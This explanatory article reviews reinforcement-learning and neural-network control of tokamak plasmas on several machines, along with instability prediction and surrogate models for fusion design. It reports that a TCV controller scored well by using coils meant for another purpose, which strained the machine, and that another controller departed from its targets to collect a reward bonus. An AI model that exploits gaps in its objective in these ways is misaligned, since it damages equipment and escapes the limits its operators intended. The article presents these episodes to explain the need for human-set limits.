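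In a sixth demonstration, the network kept two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel for 200 ms. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have done this too, but only after extensive programming and tuning. The errors are measured from a target, so they don't show whether the network did better than TCV's usual controller would have in the same pulse. The smallest errors are at the limit of measurement, because the method used to work out the plasma boundary afterwards is typically accurate to about 1 cm. In the first test, the network controlled the plasma for roughly 0.9 seconds.

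### Coils meant for another purpose

In an early experiment, a network kept a plasma stable for two seconds, which surprised physicists who had spent years refining their own controllers. But it did so partly with coils installed for a different purpose, and using them that way put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy but asked the DeepMind team "please not to use it again". The team removed those coils from the set that the network could command and retrained it. Martin Riedmiller, one of the team's leaders, described the episode in a 2023 interview, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes in its collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour.

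This is one team member's recollection, with no figure for the strain, and the 2022 paper doesn't mention it. It is still instructive because the plasma was stable and the score was high, so the measures used in training showed no problem. Nobody had written a rule to leave those coils alone, because engineers who tune a controller by hand wouldn't have needed one. The training lacked that knowledge, and people caught the omission only because they knew the hardware and looked at how the network had achieved its result.

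Removing a coil from the network's outputs was more reliable than a penalty would have been, because a network trained with a penalty may still use the coil if the reward is large enough or the conditions are unfamiliar. TCV's power supplies also sometimes stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, but the team couldn't remove those coils because the network needed them. Instead, the team added a term to the reward that discouraged currents near zero, and the network learned to push through the reversal with a higher voltage.

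A loosely stated goal can also have a good outcome. When the team specified a steady position and current but no shape, the network made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability altogether. The same search produced an elegant solution in this case and a damaging one in the other, and the score did not reflect the difference. Operating limits protect a machine from such surprises only if somebody has thought to set them.

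### Comparisons with conventional controllers

Learned controllers still needed to become more accurate. The TCV network left small persistent errors in some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation. Brendan Tracey, one of its developers, and colleagues tried to improve accuracy in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023). In simulation, they improved shape accuracy by up to 65%, substantially reduced the persistent error in plasma current, and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. These gains are relative to an earlier learned controller, so they don't show whether learned control is better than conventional control.

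Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company, has made that comparison more directly with researchers at the University of California San Diego, whose staff it supported. They first used raw magnetic signals to hold plasma in fixed shapes on the DIII-D tokamak, as reported in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues then trained a network to follow targets that change during a pulse, as reported in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026). They chose 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 reconstructions of past DIII-D plasmas and switched the target at random every quarter of a second. Training took about a day on a single graphics processor.

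The network controlled DIII-D in two pulses. In one, it moved the X-point inward by 5 cm. The other differed mainly in the target for the plasma's centre, which was 2.5 cm further out. The researchers also compared their network with DIII-D's conventional "isoflux" controller, which adjusts the coils until the magnetic flux is equal at a set of chosen points. They ran both in a second simulator, which they had not used for training. Each cell in the table below gives the mean shape error, then the X-point error, in centimetres.

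| Task | Network, training simulator | Network, second simulator | Isoflux, second simulator | Network, DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one shape | 4.02 / 1.03 | 4.50 / 2.76 | 1.87 / 1.04 | 3.41 / 6.91 |
| Before the X-point move | 4.19 / 1.47 | 3.42 / 2.50 | 2.73 / 1.42 | 2.58 / 2.80 |
| After the X-point move | 5.59 / 2.08 | 3.73 / 2.63 | 2.65 / 2.76 | 3.16 / 4.15 |

Isoflux kept the shape closer to its target in all three tasks. Sorokin and colleagues point out that engineers had tuned isoflux for these conditions, and they claim that their network has the advantage of working with broken sensors. During training, they switched off a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each run. They then tested the network in simulation without the 33 of 114 sensors that were actually unavailable at DIII-D. Its mean shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a network trained for exactly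 that set of failures and 5.4 cm for one trained with only 10% of sensors missing. Tolerating broken sensors would be useful in a power plant, where people couldn't easily replace sensors inside the vessel. But the test compared networks only with one another, so it doesn't show how isoflux would perform with the same sensors missing.

The Chinese company ENN has compared the two kinds of controller on a real machine. Its EXL-50U is a spherical tokamak, a compact design in which the plasma looks more like a cored apple than a ring. Losing vertical control is a serious problem there. In one run of 251 pulses, 38% ended in a disruption, and vertical displacement caused 77% of those. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, gave a network this single task. It read the plasma's height $Z$ relative to the target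 and set one coil voltage, and its reward was

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

which is positive whenever the plasma moves closer to its target height.

The network took control in more than ten pulses. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared it with EXL-50U's usual controller, which uses proportional, integral and derivative terms like the MAST-U equation given earlier. They measured the usual controller over the 100 ms just before the handover and the network over the 100 ms just after it. Both typically kept the plasma within an average of 1 to 5 mm of its target. The network used less voltage in all seven pulses, although its reward didn't include voltage.

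Seven out of seven is unlikely to be luck, but the conventional controller always went first, and the result would be the same if plasmas were slightly easier to hold in the later window. Alternating the order would resolve this with little extra effort. Simulation partly supports the voltage saving. When the target height rose and fell by 5 cm, the network used about a third less voltage than the conventional controller, but its time-weighted error was about twice as large. Adding an integral term, an old remedy for persistent errors, made the network the most accurate of the five controllers tested, and it still used less voltage than the conventional one.

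### Where simulator and machine disagree

These controllers could transfer to real machines because the magnetic part of the physics is well understood. Degrave and colleagues note that every present-day tokamak obeys the equations their simulator solves, and see no reason why future ones shouldn't. In practice, the difficulties come from factors outside these equations, such as sensors, power supplies and changing conditions within the plasma.

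In all three tasks, the network's X-point error was larger on DIII-D than in either simulator. In the worst case it was 6.91 cm, compared with 1.03 cm in the simulator where the network had trained. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may have a systematic offset. The conventional software corrects for this offset using years of calibration, and a network that bypasses the software loses the correction. Their explanation is tentative, but it resembles the episode with the coils at TCV. In both cases, the older system seems to have contained knowledge about the machine that nobody had passed on to the new one.

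The EXL-50U team had to fit their simulator to past pulses. To match two real plasmas, they multiplied the simulated height signal by 2.6 in one case and 2.3 in the other, and added noise. Without these changes, the second simulated plasma made large excursions or escaped control, while the real one had only oscillated. After this fitting, the trained network kept control for 200 ms in one pulse, but during the second half, as the plasma current fell, the plasma began to drift and oscillate more strongly because the machine no longer behaved as it had in training.

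Some of the work on other tokamaks has been done only in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), also at Next Step Fusion, trained a network to start up plasmas in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The network increases the current and density, enlarges the plasma and lifts it off the inner wall into a shape with two X-points, while a conventional controller handles the vertical drift. Over 1,024 test cases, the network formed the shape in 86% and still held it at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. For currents between 300 and 350 kA, it held the shape to the end in 28%. Adishchev and colleagues believe that some of those high-current targets are physically impossible without extra heating. They intend the network for planning pulses offline, where a failed run wastes only computing time.

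The reward had a side effect here as well. Adishchev and colleagues gave a large bonus for reaching the two-X-point shape, because otherwise a network could score fairly well by leaving the plasma against the wall. Their network stretched the plasma much faster than the targets specified. They argue that this makes the transition smoother, which may be right, but the network departed from its instructions because the bonus made doing so worthwhile.

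For HL-3, another Chinese machine, Wu and colleagues replaced the physics simulator with a model learned from experimental data and trained the controller on that. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) list HL-3, TCV and DIII-D as machines where reinforcement learning has controlled plasmas. EXL-50U now belongs on that list too. Kerboua-Benlarbi and colleagues trained similar controllers for the French tokamak WEST in 2024 on a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, but WEST isn't on the list, so that work probably stayed in simulation. EAST isn't on the list either, but neural networks have played a more limited role on the real machine, estimating how the plasma is responding so that software can retune a conventional controller during the pulse.

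### Keeping the conventional controller

Britain's MAST-U has taken a similar approach to shape control. Its conventional controller relies on "virtual circuits", which are recipes for changing several coil currents at once so that one feature of the plasma moves and the others stay put. A small change in the currents, $\delta I$, changes the shape by

$$\delta P = S\,\delta I$$

where $P$ lists the shape measurements and the matrix $S$ records how strongly each one responds to each coil. To get the recipes, the software inverts this relation and finds the smallest change in current that produces the requested change in shape, $\delta I = S^{+}\delta P$, where $S^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $S$.

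The matrix changes as the plasma changes. Calculating it from the physics equations takes at least several seconds, longer than a MAST-U pulse allows, so experts prepare a few matrices beforehand and schedule when to switch between them. If the plasma departs from the plan, these matrices no longer fit it. In an earlier paper also titled *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict seven shape measurements from the coil currents and a few properties of the plasma. They used about 1.7 million simulated plasmas, generated from starting points in 33 past pulses. Software can now produce a new matrix roughly every 5 ms by slightly changing each current fed into the network and recalculating the shape.

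The networks never command a coil. They supply numbers to the existing controller, whose own settings and protection system stay the same. Before relying on them, the MAST-U team ran them alongside the conventional system during real pulses and recorded the commands that would have resulted. Amorisco and colleagues then used them for control in four pulses of increasing difficulty:

- In the first, the networks helped to hold a constant shape, and the pulse ran for its full planned duration.
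- The second followed deliberate changes in shape until 563 ms, when a protection system for sensors in the wall ended the pulse. The team doesn't attribute this to the networks. Other attempts at this kind of shape in the same session had met a similar limit, and the team suspects that a bias in a position estimate was involved.
- The third completed a difficult move to a taller plasma with a long exhaust leg, then lost control of the shape at about 380 ms when the plasma touched part of the wall. The simulation beforehand hadn't predicted the contact.
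- The fourth controlled all seven measurements at once, which operators normally avoid, and reached its planned shutdown phase at 1 second, with two large departures from the target shape on the way.

Amorisco and colleagues didn't have enough machine time for a systematic comparison with the old schedules, and they claim no improvement in accuracy. They do give an unusually clear account of a difficulty in the fourth pulse. Around the time of the first departure, two of the seven measurements responded to the coils in almost the same way. Correcting one without moving the other then takes very large changes in the coil currents, which amplify any error in the matrix. Suppose there are two coils, and changes $a$ and $b$ in their currents move one measurement by $a + b$ and the other by $a + 1.01b$. To move the first by 1 unit and keep the second still, the controller needs $a = 101$ and $b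 = -100$.

The team saw this in the matrix and could propose a standard mathematical remedy that limits such commands, without retraining any network. They do not say that the large commands caused the departure. Still, they had far more evidence to work with than the DIII-D researchers, who could only suggest a reason for their network's misplaced X-point. In exchange for this transparency, the scheme keeps the limitations of the old controller, which still corrects each error through a linear approximation.

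### Seconds of control and months of operation

All the controllers that ran on real machines worked within limits that people had set and could revoke. At TCV, a conventional controller formed the plasma first, and on EXL-50U the usual controller took back control when the network's allotted time ended. At MAST-U, the protection system ended a pulse regardless of what the networks were doing. Degrave and colleagues say that their controllers are "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions" and that a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions needs a simpler fallback controller or an automatic cut-off.

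These experiments included too few pulses to measure reliability well. If a network completed ten similar pulses without losing control, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a network that failed that often would have about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. Xing and colleagues cite a survey showing that operators at JET had reduced the share of pulses ending in disruption from about 15% to below 4%. A learned controller would need 74 pulses in a row without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was below 4%, and a power plant would need a far lower rate.

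A long run would pose problems that a short one doesn't. The first TCV test involved about 9,000 commands, sent at 10,000 a second, and a month of continuous operation at that rate would involve about 26 billion. Over that month, sensors would drift and fail and the wall would wear, so a network trained on the original machine would be controlling a slightly different one. The plasma in a power plant would also differ, because fusion reactions would supply most of its heat. A change in its shape could alter the heating, which would alter the pressure and then the shape again. The TCV simulator left out the physics of heat transport, and none of these experiments produced a plasma that mainly heated itself.

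Existing machines could run longer trials of AI control. EAST and WEST both held plasmas for more than 1,000 seconds in early 2025. A 1,000-second trial would be about a thousand times as long as the first TCV test, but would still cover less than 0.05% of a month.

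## Tokamak experiments in which AI predicted and avoided instabilities

A plasma can match its target shape and still be close to a tearing mode, an instability in which magnetic islands form. Magnet controllers correct errors that sensors already measure, but avoiding a tearing mode requires changing the plasma before the islands form. This takes a predictor that estimates the risk from present measurements and a controller that acts on the estimate in time. Most published attempts to do both used the DIII-D tokamak.

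### From sensor data to a probability

The predictor used in PACMAN's tearing-mode experiment was built from data on 6,050 past DIII-D pulses, 1,476 of which contained a tearing mode. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, divided these pulses into 677,494 moments 20 ms apart and described each moment with 42 numbers. Fourteen are single values, such as heating power and plasma current. The other 28 summarise seven profiles, which are curves showing how a quantity such as temperature, density or rotation varies from the plasma's core to its edge.

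Software labelled a tearing mode whenever magnetic fluctuations peaked above 12 gauss for 50 ms. The team then withheld those fluctuation signals from the network, which could otherwise have scored well by recognising modes that had already begun.

The network uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live given their symptoms. Here the "death" is a tearing mode. Pulses that ended without one are still useful, because they show that the plasma lasted at least that long. If $T$ is the time until a mode appears and $x$ stands for the 42 numbers, the probability of a mode within a chosen period $h$ is

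$$P(T \le h \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{2} w_k(x)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln h - \mu_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network supplies the weights $w_k$, which add up to 1, and the centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ of two curves. For example, if one curve had all the weight, a median time of 1 second and a spread of 0.8, the probability of a mode within half a second would be about 19%.

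In tests on DIII-D data, the predictor compared cases that led to a tearing mode with cases that didn't, and it rated the first kind as riskier in 85% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. With the alarm set at 20%, it gave more than 500 ms of warning for most of the tearing modes it caught.

Other accounts of the Princeton group's work give different warning times. SciTechDaily reports about 200 ms. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) reports more than 100 ms, and *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) reports more than 500 ms. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the warning time depends on the pulse and on the threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The figures also tend to describe modes that the predictor caught, because a missed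 mode has no warning time.

Nobody can read the reasons for an alarm from the network's weights, so Farre-Kaga and colleagues used Shapley analysis, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. In their experiment, the core electron temperature and the peaking of the rotation profile had the largest influence on the prediction. This explains the network's estimate, but it doesn't prove that changing the rotation would prevent a mode. The effects of inputs that rise and fall together are also hard to separate, so the team left some of these inputs out of the analysis.

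### The first reinforcement-learning trial

An earlier controller cut the heating, roughly speaking, whenever the predicted probability of tearing passed a threshold. Cutting the heating lowers the pressure, but Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that lower pressure makes tearing more likely in some plasmas, so they trained a second network to choose the response.

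Their predictor takes the plasma's profiles and the proposed commands, and estimates two things 25 ms ahead. One is the normalised pressure $\beta_N$, which compares the plasma's pressure with the magnetic field and current that confine it. The other is "tearability" $T$, a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a tearing mode. Physics simulations of tearing were too slow, so this predictor served as the training environment for the controller. The reward was

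$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T < k\\ k - T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the threshold $k$ set at 0.5, the controller's reward for a plasma with a pressure of 2.3 is 2.3 at a tearability of 0.49 and −0.01 at 0.51. Raising the pressure therefore increases the reward, unless it pushes tearability above the threshold, in which case the reward falls below zero.

On DIII-D, the AI controller adjusted the total power of the heating beams and the plasma's triangularity (how strongly D-shaped its cross-section is). Conventional software converted these two targets into magnet currents and settings for eight separate beams. The team chose conditions like those planned for ITER, in which magnetic islands form near the wall and easily stop rotating, so tearing often ends in a disruption.

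| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| AI, threshold 0.2 | Low tearability until 5 s, then a large instability at 5.5 s and a disruption |
| AI, threshold 0.5 | Reached the planned end of the main phase |
| AI, threshold 0.7 | Reached the planned end, with tearability around 0.7 after 3.5 s |
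| AI, with microwave heating added | Lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 s for an unrelated reason, later disrupted |

The most cautious controller failed because its training did not include the minimum beam power that engineers had set to keep the plasma from dropping into a state that holds heat less well. As the predicted risk rose, the controller tried to reduce beam power further, but the power was already at the minimum. Nuclear News' *AI can predict and prevent fusion plasma instabilities in milliseconds* (2024) reported warnings of up to 300 ms, "enough time for an AI controller to adjust". In the paper by Seo and colleagues, the 300 ms warning came from this pulse, which still disrupted.

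Before the AI took over, every pulse in the session except the low-pressure one disrupted, and only two did afterwards. This is encouraging, but the team didn't alternate the two kinds of control, and its "before" group includes pulses that tore before the AI switched on. The paper also reports that the tearability score stayed just below 0.5 in the best pulse. That score comes from the model used to train the controller, so the plasma's survival is stronger evidence.

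### PACMAN's four stages

Seo and colleagues built a controller for one task. PACMAN, which the Princeton group published in *Nuclear Fusion* in July 2026, is a common framework for many. As *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* explains, each cycle has four stages:

1. The input stage collects the latest measurements and checks for faults, such as an impossible temperature or an out-of-date reading.
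2. The model stage runs the learned models, which estimate the plasma's present state or predict an event.
3. The controller stage converts those estimates into requests for heating power, mirror angles, gas or magnet currents.
4. The output stage looks for conflicting requests, holds each one between a preset minimum and maximum, and passes it to DIII-D's existing control software, which applies limits of its own.

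Models can't exchange data with each other, and neither can controllers, so researchers can add or remove a model or controller without disturbing the rest. According to Rothstein in SciTechDaily, the framework and its first model took months to install, and the second model took a couple of days.

PACMAN usually responds to a problem by doing nothing. If an essential measurement is faulty, the controller that depends on it sends no command. If two controllers make conflicting requests, the output stage sends neither and alerts the operators. This is cruder than SciTechDaily suggests when it says the system "resolves" conflicts. The developers call this approach naive and acknowledge that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. For instance, if a sensor failed while a tearing mode was approaching, PACMAN would not try to prevent it. They suggest that future versions could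 start a safe shutdown instead.

### The five experiments on DIII-D

The cycle of about 20 ms is typical, but the time available varied with the task:

| Experiment | Equipment commanded | Time to run the model (ms) | Time allowed (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of pressure and of an insulating layer inside the plasma | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 | 50 |
| Avoidance of tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 | Under 10 |
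| Prediction of energy bursts from the plasma's edge | None directly | 0.2 | 2 |
| Suppression of waves driven by fast particles | Beams | 0.65 | About 5 |
| Control of density and rotation profiles | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 | 20 |

Only the first used a network trained by reinforcement learning to determine the commands outright, within hard limits. The others combined learned models with older methods. To suppress the waves, for example, a network measured their strength, and a conventional proportional rule adjusted the beam power. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* calls all five successful, but it mainly describes the design and refers readers to separate publications for detailed results.

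Farre-Kaga and colleagues report how the predictor performed in each of the 11 pulses of the tearing-mode experiment. Following the stepped rule described earlier, the controller moved microwave beams one at a time to the surface where tearing was likely to start. On that surface, each magnetic field line closes on itself after two trips the long way around the ring and one the short way. Microwaves can drive a current there, which helps to keep islands from growing.

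In the first three pulses, nobody acted on the predictions, and tearing modes appeared as predicted. In the last three, the controller redirected the microwaves under the same unstable conditions, and no tearing modes appeared. If control made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of all three tearing modes occurring in the uncontrolled pulses. The result is evidence that the controller prevented tearing modes, although the controlled pulses all came last.

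The paper reports that the predictor succeeded in 9 of 11 pulses (82%). Both failures came at a lower plasma current, where a different instability triggered the tearing mode. The nine successes include the three controlled pulses, but an alarm is difficult to verify once the controller acts on it, because if the plasma then stays stable, the controller may have prevented a mode or the alarm may have been false. Comparison pulses without control are the only good check, and operators could not run them on a machine where they can't risk a disruption.

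### Several heating systems at once

DIII-D's microwaves come from gyrotrons, each with a steerable mirror. In the tearing-mode experiment, each gyrotron had one of two jobs at any moment. A later program called ECHO treats the gyrotrons as a group. Researchers or a PACMAN controller specify how much heat should arrive at each depth in the plasma, and ECHO finds a combination of mirror angles and powers that comes close to producing that heating.

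*Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controller chooses where to aim the heating beams. A neural network trained on about 2.2 million runs of the physics code TORBEAM predicts where each beam would deposit its heat. It can evaluate 245 combinations of gyrotron and angle in about 0.32 ms, compared with roughly 50 ms for the real-time version of TORBEAM. A genetic algorithm then searches for a good overall arrangement of the beams. It starts with 250 candidates and, over 25 generations, keeps the best and mixes and randomly alters others. This conventional search takes about 17 ms, which is most of the computing time. The mirrors that steer the beams take longer, needing 100 to 200 ms for a large movement.

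In one pulse, ECHO matched its first target with five gyrotrons. One failed just as the target changed to a pattern with two peaks, and ECHO rearranged the other four to match it. In a second pulse with a failure, ECHO calculated suitable new settings, but a hardware error kept the mirrors from moving, so Farre-Kaga and colleagues call that demonstration simulated. SciTechDaily reports that PACMAN controlled all six of DIII-D's gyrotrons at once.

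Temperature measurements confirmed that the heat arrived close to the intended depth, though it spread over about twice the calculated width. ECHO also could not produce the target pattern when researchers lowered the magnetic field too far, because no mirror angle would have worked.

People choose the target profiles, alarm thresholds and maximum heating power for PACMAN and ECHO, and physicists review each pulse before adjusting the controllers for the next. On the scale of delegation used here, PACMAN acts within limits that people set and can revoke. The reinforcement-learning controller has wide freedom over heating during a pulse, but it can't change the kind of plasma it is set to produce.

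### A controller trained only on past data

Plasma rotation affects tearing instabilities, so a controller that could set the whole rotation profile might help avoid them. Simulators reproduce the magnetic physics in the shape-control experiments well enough to train a controller, but they reproduce rotation too poorly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a rotation controller without a physics simulator.

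Researchers used about 18,000 past DIII-D pulses, each with roughly four seconds of data, to train 25 networks that predict how the plasma will change over the next 20 ms. The networks differ slightly, and most give different predictions where data are scarce. For each of the controller's practice runs, the software picked one network at random to simulate the tokamak, so that the controller couldn't rely on the errors of any single network. The controller could change the power and torque of the beams, the gas supply and the microwave power. Its reward decreased as the squared difference between the actual and target rotation at 33 points increased.

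In simulated tests, this controller had the lowest error of 13 methods, 29.5 compared with 32.1 for the next best. However, the test environment averaged the same 25 networks used to train this controller, which may have favoured it.

Sonker and colleagues show one pulse on the real machine. The controller took over at 1.5 seconds and moved the rotation towards its target. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the controller increased the gas sharply and reduced the torque slightly. The rotation fell by more than the added gas alone could explain. The team suspects a nonlinear effect that then held the rotation at its new level.

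At 4.5 seconds, the target rotation rose slightly. Rotation near the core jumped far more than requested. The researchers looked for two known instabilities that might explain the jump but found no clear evidence of either. At about 5.2 seconds, the rotation moved back towards the target, though the controller did not contribute to this. Someone who saw only the rotation graph could mistake the recovery for good control. A repeat pulse with the heating and gas held constant would show how much of the movement happens by itself.

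The rotation also stayed at a steady distance from its target. Sonker and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch in data. Training used smooth profiles that software had reconstructed after each pulse, while the live controller had to use noisier estimates made within milliseconds. More than a decade of upgrades had also changed the tokamak, so old commands no longer reproduce old pulses.

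### What false alarms and missed disruptions cost

Predictors can miss disruptions or raise false alarms, and one that catches nearly every disruption can still raise mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pulses, 20 are heading for a disruption. A predictor that catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 misses one disruption and raises 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms are real.

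Whether a disruption predictor is accurate enough depends on the consequences of its false alarms and missed disruptions. A false alarm that shuts down a power plant interrupts electricity sales, and the cooling and reheating wear down components. Repairs after a missed disruption may take months, because neutrons from fusion make the inside of the vessel radioactive.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shutdown always prevents the disruption and loses one day of output, while a disruption loses 60 days. The predictor then reduces the total loss from 1,200 days (20 disruptions) to 128 days (68 shutdowns and one disruption). But if a disruption lost only three days, the predictor would increase the total loss from 60 days to 71. In general, an action that causes a loss $a$ and reliably prevents a loss $D$ is worthwhile when the probability of disruption is above $a/D$.

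This is a good argument for stepped responses like the one in the tearing-mode experiment. Redirecting one microwave beam has little downside, so a 10% risk can justify it even if a shutdown would need much stronger evidence.

A plant that ran continuously would also need a far lower false-alarm rate than pulsed experiments do. A predictor that makes an estimate every 20 ms makes 4.3 million a day, so one false alarm per million estimates would mean about four a day.

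### Learning about disruptions on other machines

Large tokamaks can't supply many examples of the disruptions that a predictor has to recognise. Even a few could irreversibly damage ITER's inner wall, according to Seo and colleagues. Yet a predictor would have to catch 59 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of them. Teams can collect some examples at low plasma current, where the forces are smaller, but the predictor then has to work in stronger plasmas that were absent from its training data. Every new machine, including SPARC, will start with no disruption data of its own.

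For some tasks, simulations can supply the missing training data. ECHO's network learned from a trusted physics code, so engineers could train a version for a new tokamak before the machine ran. This approach is harder for tearing modes because the detailed calculations are slow, and *Interpreting AI for Fusion* notes that experiments haven't validated one of the standard measures of tearing stability.

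The main alternative is to use data from existing tokamaks. William Tang's group at Princeton, an early leader in this work, trained a neural network on data from one machine and tested it on another. According to *AI accelerates fusion energy research* (Greenwald, 2019), ITER would need 30 ms of warning. That might be enough to trigger an emergency system that softens a disruption, but it is less time than DIII-D's mirrors need for a large movement. Tang later added a "sensitivity score" that shows in real time which factors contributed to an alarm, to give a controller some guidance on what to change.

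Two tests on China's EAST tokamak show that predictors trained with data from other machines can work with few examples of local disruptions. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues trained a predictor on more than a thousand pulses from two American tokamaks, thousands of EAST pulses that had not disrupted, and only 20 that had. It scored 0.959 on EAST, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues trained a network on J-TEXT, a much smaller Chinese machine, and adapted it with 20 EAST pulses. It performed about as well as a network trained on roughly 1,900 EAST pulses.

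Both tests used recorded data, so neither predictor had to prevent a disruption in a live plasma. There is less evidence from more than one machine for active avoidance. Princeton Engineering reports that a machine-learning method suppressed bursts from the plasma's edge at two facilities, but the method tunes its response to each plasma as it runs, which is different from moving a trained disruption predictor from one machine to another. Adishchev and colleagues name only DIII-D for avoiding instabilities in their October 2026 list of reinforcement-learning work on tokamaks.

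The J-TEXT result is more promising for ITER because it needed only 20 pulses from the new machine instead of roughly 1,900. Zhu and colleagues still needed 20 disruptions and thousands of uneventful pulses from the new machine, and even 20 disruptions may be more than ITER can tolerate at full power.

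## AI in the design of fusion machines, and whether it brings understanding

Simulations can supply examples of plasma disruptions that could damage a real tokamak. Engineers also depend on simulations to compare designs for unbuilt machines. But a design study may need thousands or millions of runs, and the most detailed plasma simulations take weeks each. Surrogate models, the fast learned approximations mentioned earlier, are one way to reduce the computing time.

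### How researchers build a surrogate

Heat transport is a good example of what a surrogate replaces. In a simplified round plasma, the temperature $T$ at a distance $r$ from the centre follows

$$\frac{3}{2}\frac{\partial (nT)}{\partial t} = -\frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial (r\,q)}{\partial r} + S$$

where $n$ is the density, $S$ is the heating and $q$ is the heat flowing outward through each unit of area. Turbulence largely determines $q$, which makes it the slow part to calculate. A program needs its value at many depths, and needs it again whenever the temperature changes.

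Physicists can calculate $q$ with QuaLiKiz, a code that already simplifies the equations of turbulence. Van de Plassche and Citrin (2019), in *Fast modelling of turbulent transport in fusion plasmas using neural networks*, trained a network called QLKNN to give the same answers. They used a database of 300 million QuaLiKiz calculations covering a wide range of realistic tokamak conditions. In its simplest form, training such a network means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

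$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i) - q_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is one set of plasma conditions, $q_i$ is the output of QuaLiKiz and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the output of the network. Researchers normally hold back some examples for testing, because a network can reproduce the ones it trained on and still fail on new ones.

QuaLiKiz has to solve its equations again for every new set of conditions, while the neural network QLKNN only performs a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, because the heavy computation was done earlier to produce its training examples. Replacing QuaLiKiz with QLKNN made predictions of the plasma's temperature and density 1,000 to 100,000 times faster and changed the final profiles by 1 to 15%.

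The gain can be much smaller when the surrogate is one part of a larger program. Ho, Citrin and Bourdelle (2021), in *Neural network surrogate of QuaLiKiz using JET experimental data*, added the effects of impurities, rotation and magnetic geometry to an earlier version of QLKNN. Their tests in a full plasma model ran only 60 to 100 times faster, because other parts of the model had become the bottleneck. If a surrogate replaces a fraction $p$ of the original running time and does that part $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

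$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even an infinitely fast surrogate can't raise the overall speedup above $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the original time taken by the part it replaces. An overall speedup of 100 therefore means that the other parts took no more than 1% of the original time.

Extra inputs also make training data harder to produce. Testing every combination of seven values for each of ten inputs takes about 280 million calculations, while the 15 inputs in the newer network would take 4.7 trillion. Ho and colleagues avoided this by drawing their inputs from measurements on JET, so their calculations covered combinations that real plasmas had produced. The surrogate's reliable range therefore depends on the range of conditions measured on JET.

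A surrogate that matches QuaLiKiz may still be wrong about a real plasma. If the physics code overestimates the heat flow by 20% and the surrogate adds another 10%, the total is 32% too high, but comparing the two programs would reveal only the 10% error. Small errors can also make the whole calculation unstable over many steps, because an error in the heat flow changes the calculated temperature, which becomes part of the surrogate's next input. Ho and colleagues therefore tested their networks inside the full model as well as one prediction at a time.

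### Planning SPARC's first pulses

Citrin later helped to write TORAX, an open-source simulator at Google DeepMind that can use such networks as components. It solves the coupled equations for ion heat, electron heat, particle movement and the spread of electric current (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *TORAX*, 2024). TORAX is also "differentiable", meaning it can calculate how much a result would change if each setting changed slightly. For a pulse with 100 adjustable settings, testing each one separately would take 101 runs. Automatic differentiation can often calculate all 100 effects in the computing time of a few runs. An optimiser then adjusts every setting slightly in the direction that improves the result, and repeats the process.

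Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) uses TORAX to plan how it will run SPARC. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a formal partnership between the two companies, which plan to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts. They would use reinforcement learning or AlphaEvolve, a program that creates and tests new algorithms, to search for settings that produce the most fusion power or leave the widest safety margin. They are also studying whether a learned controller could sweep the plasma's exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot gets too hot.

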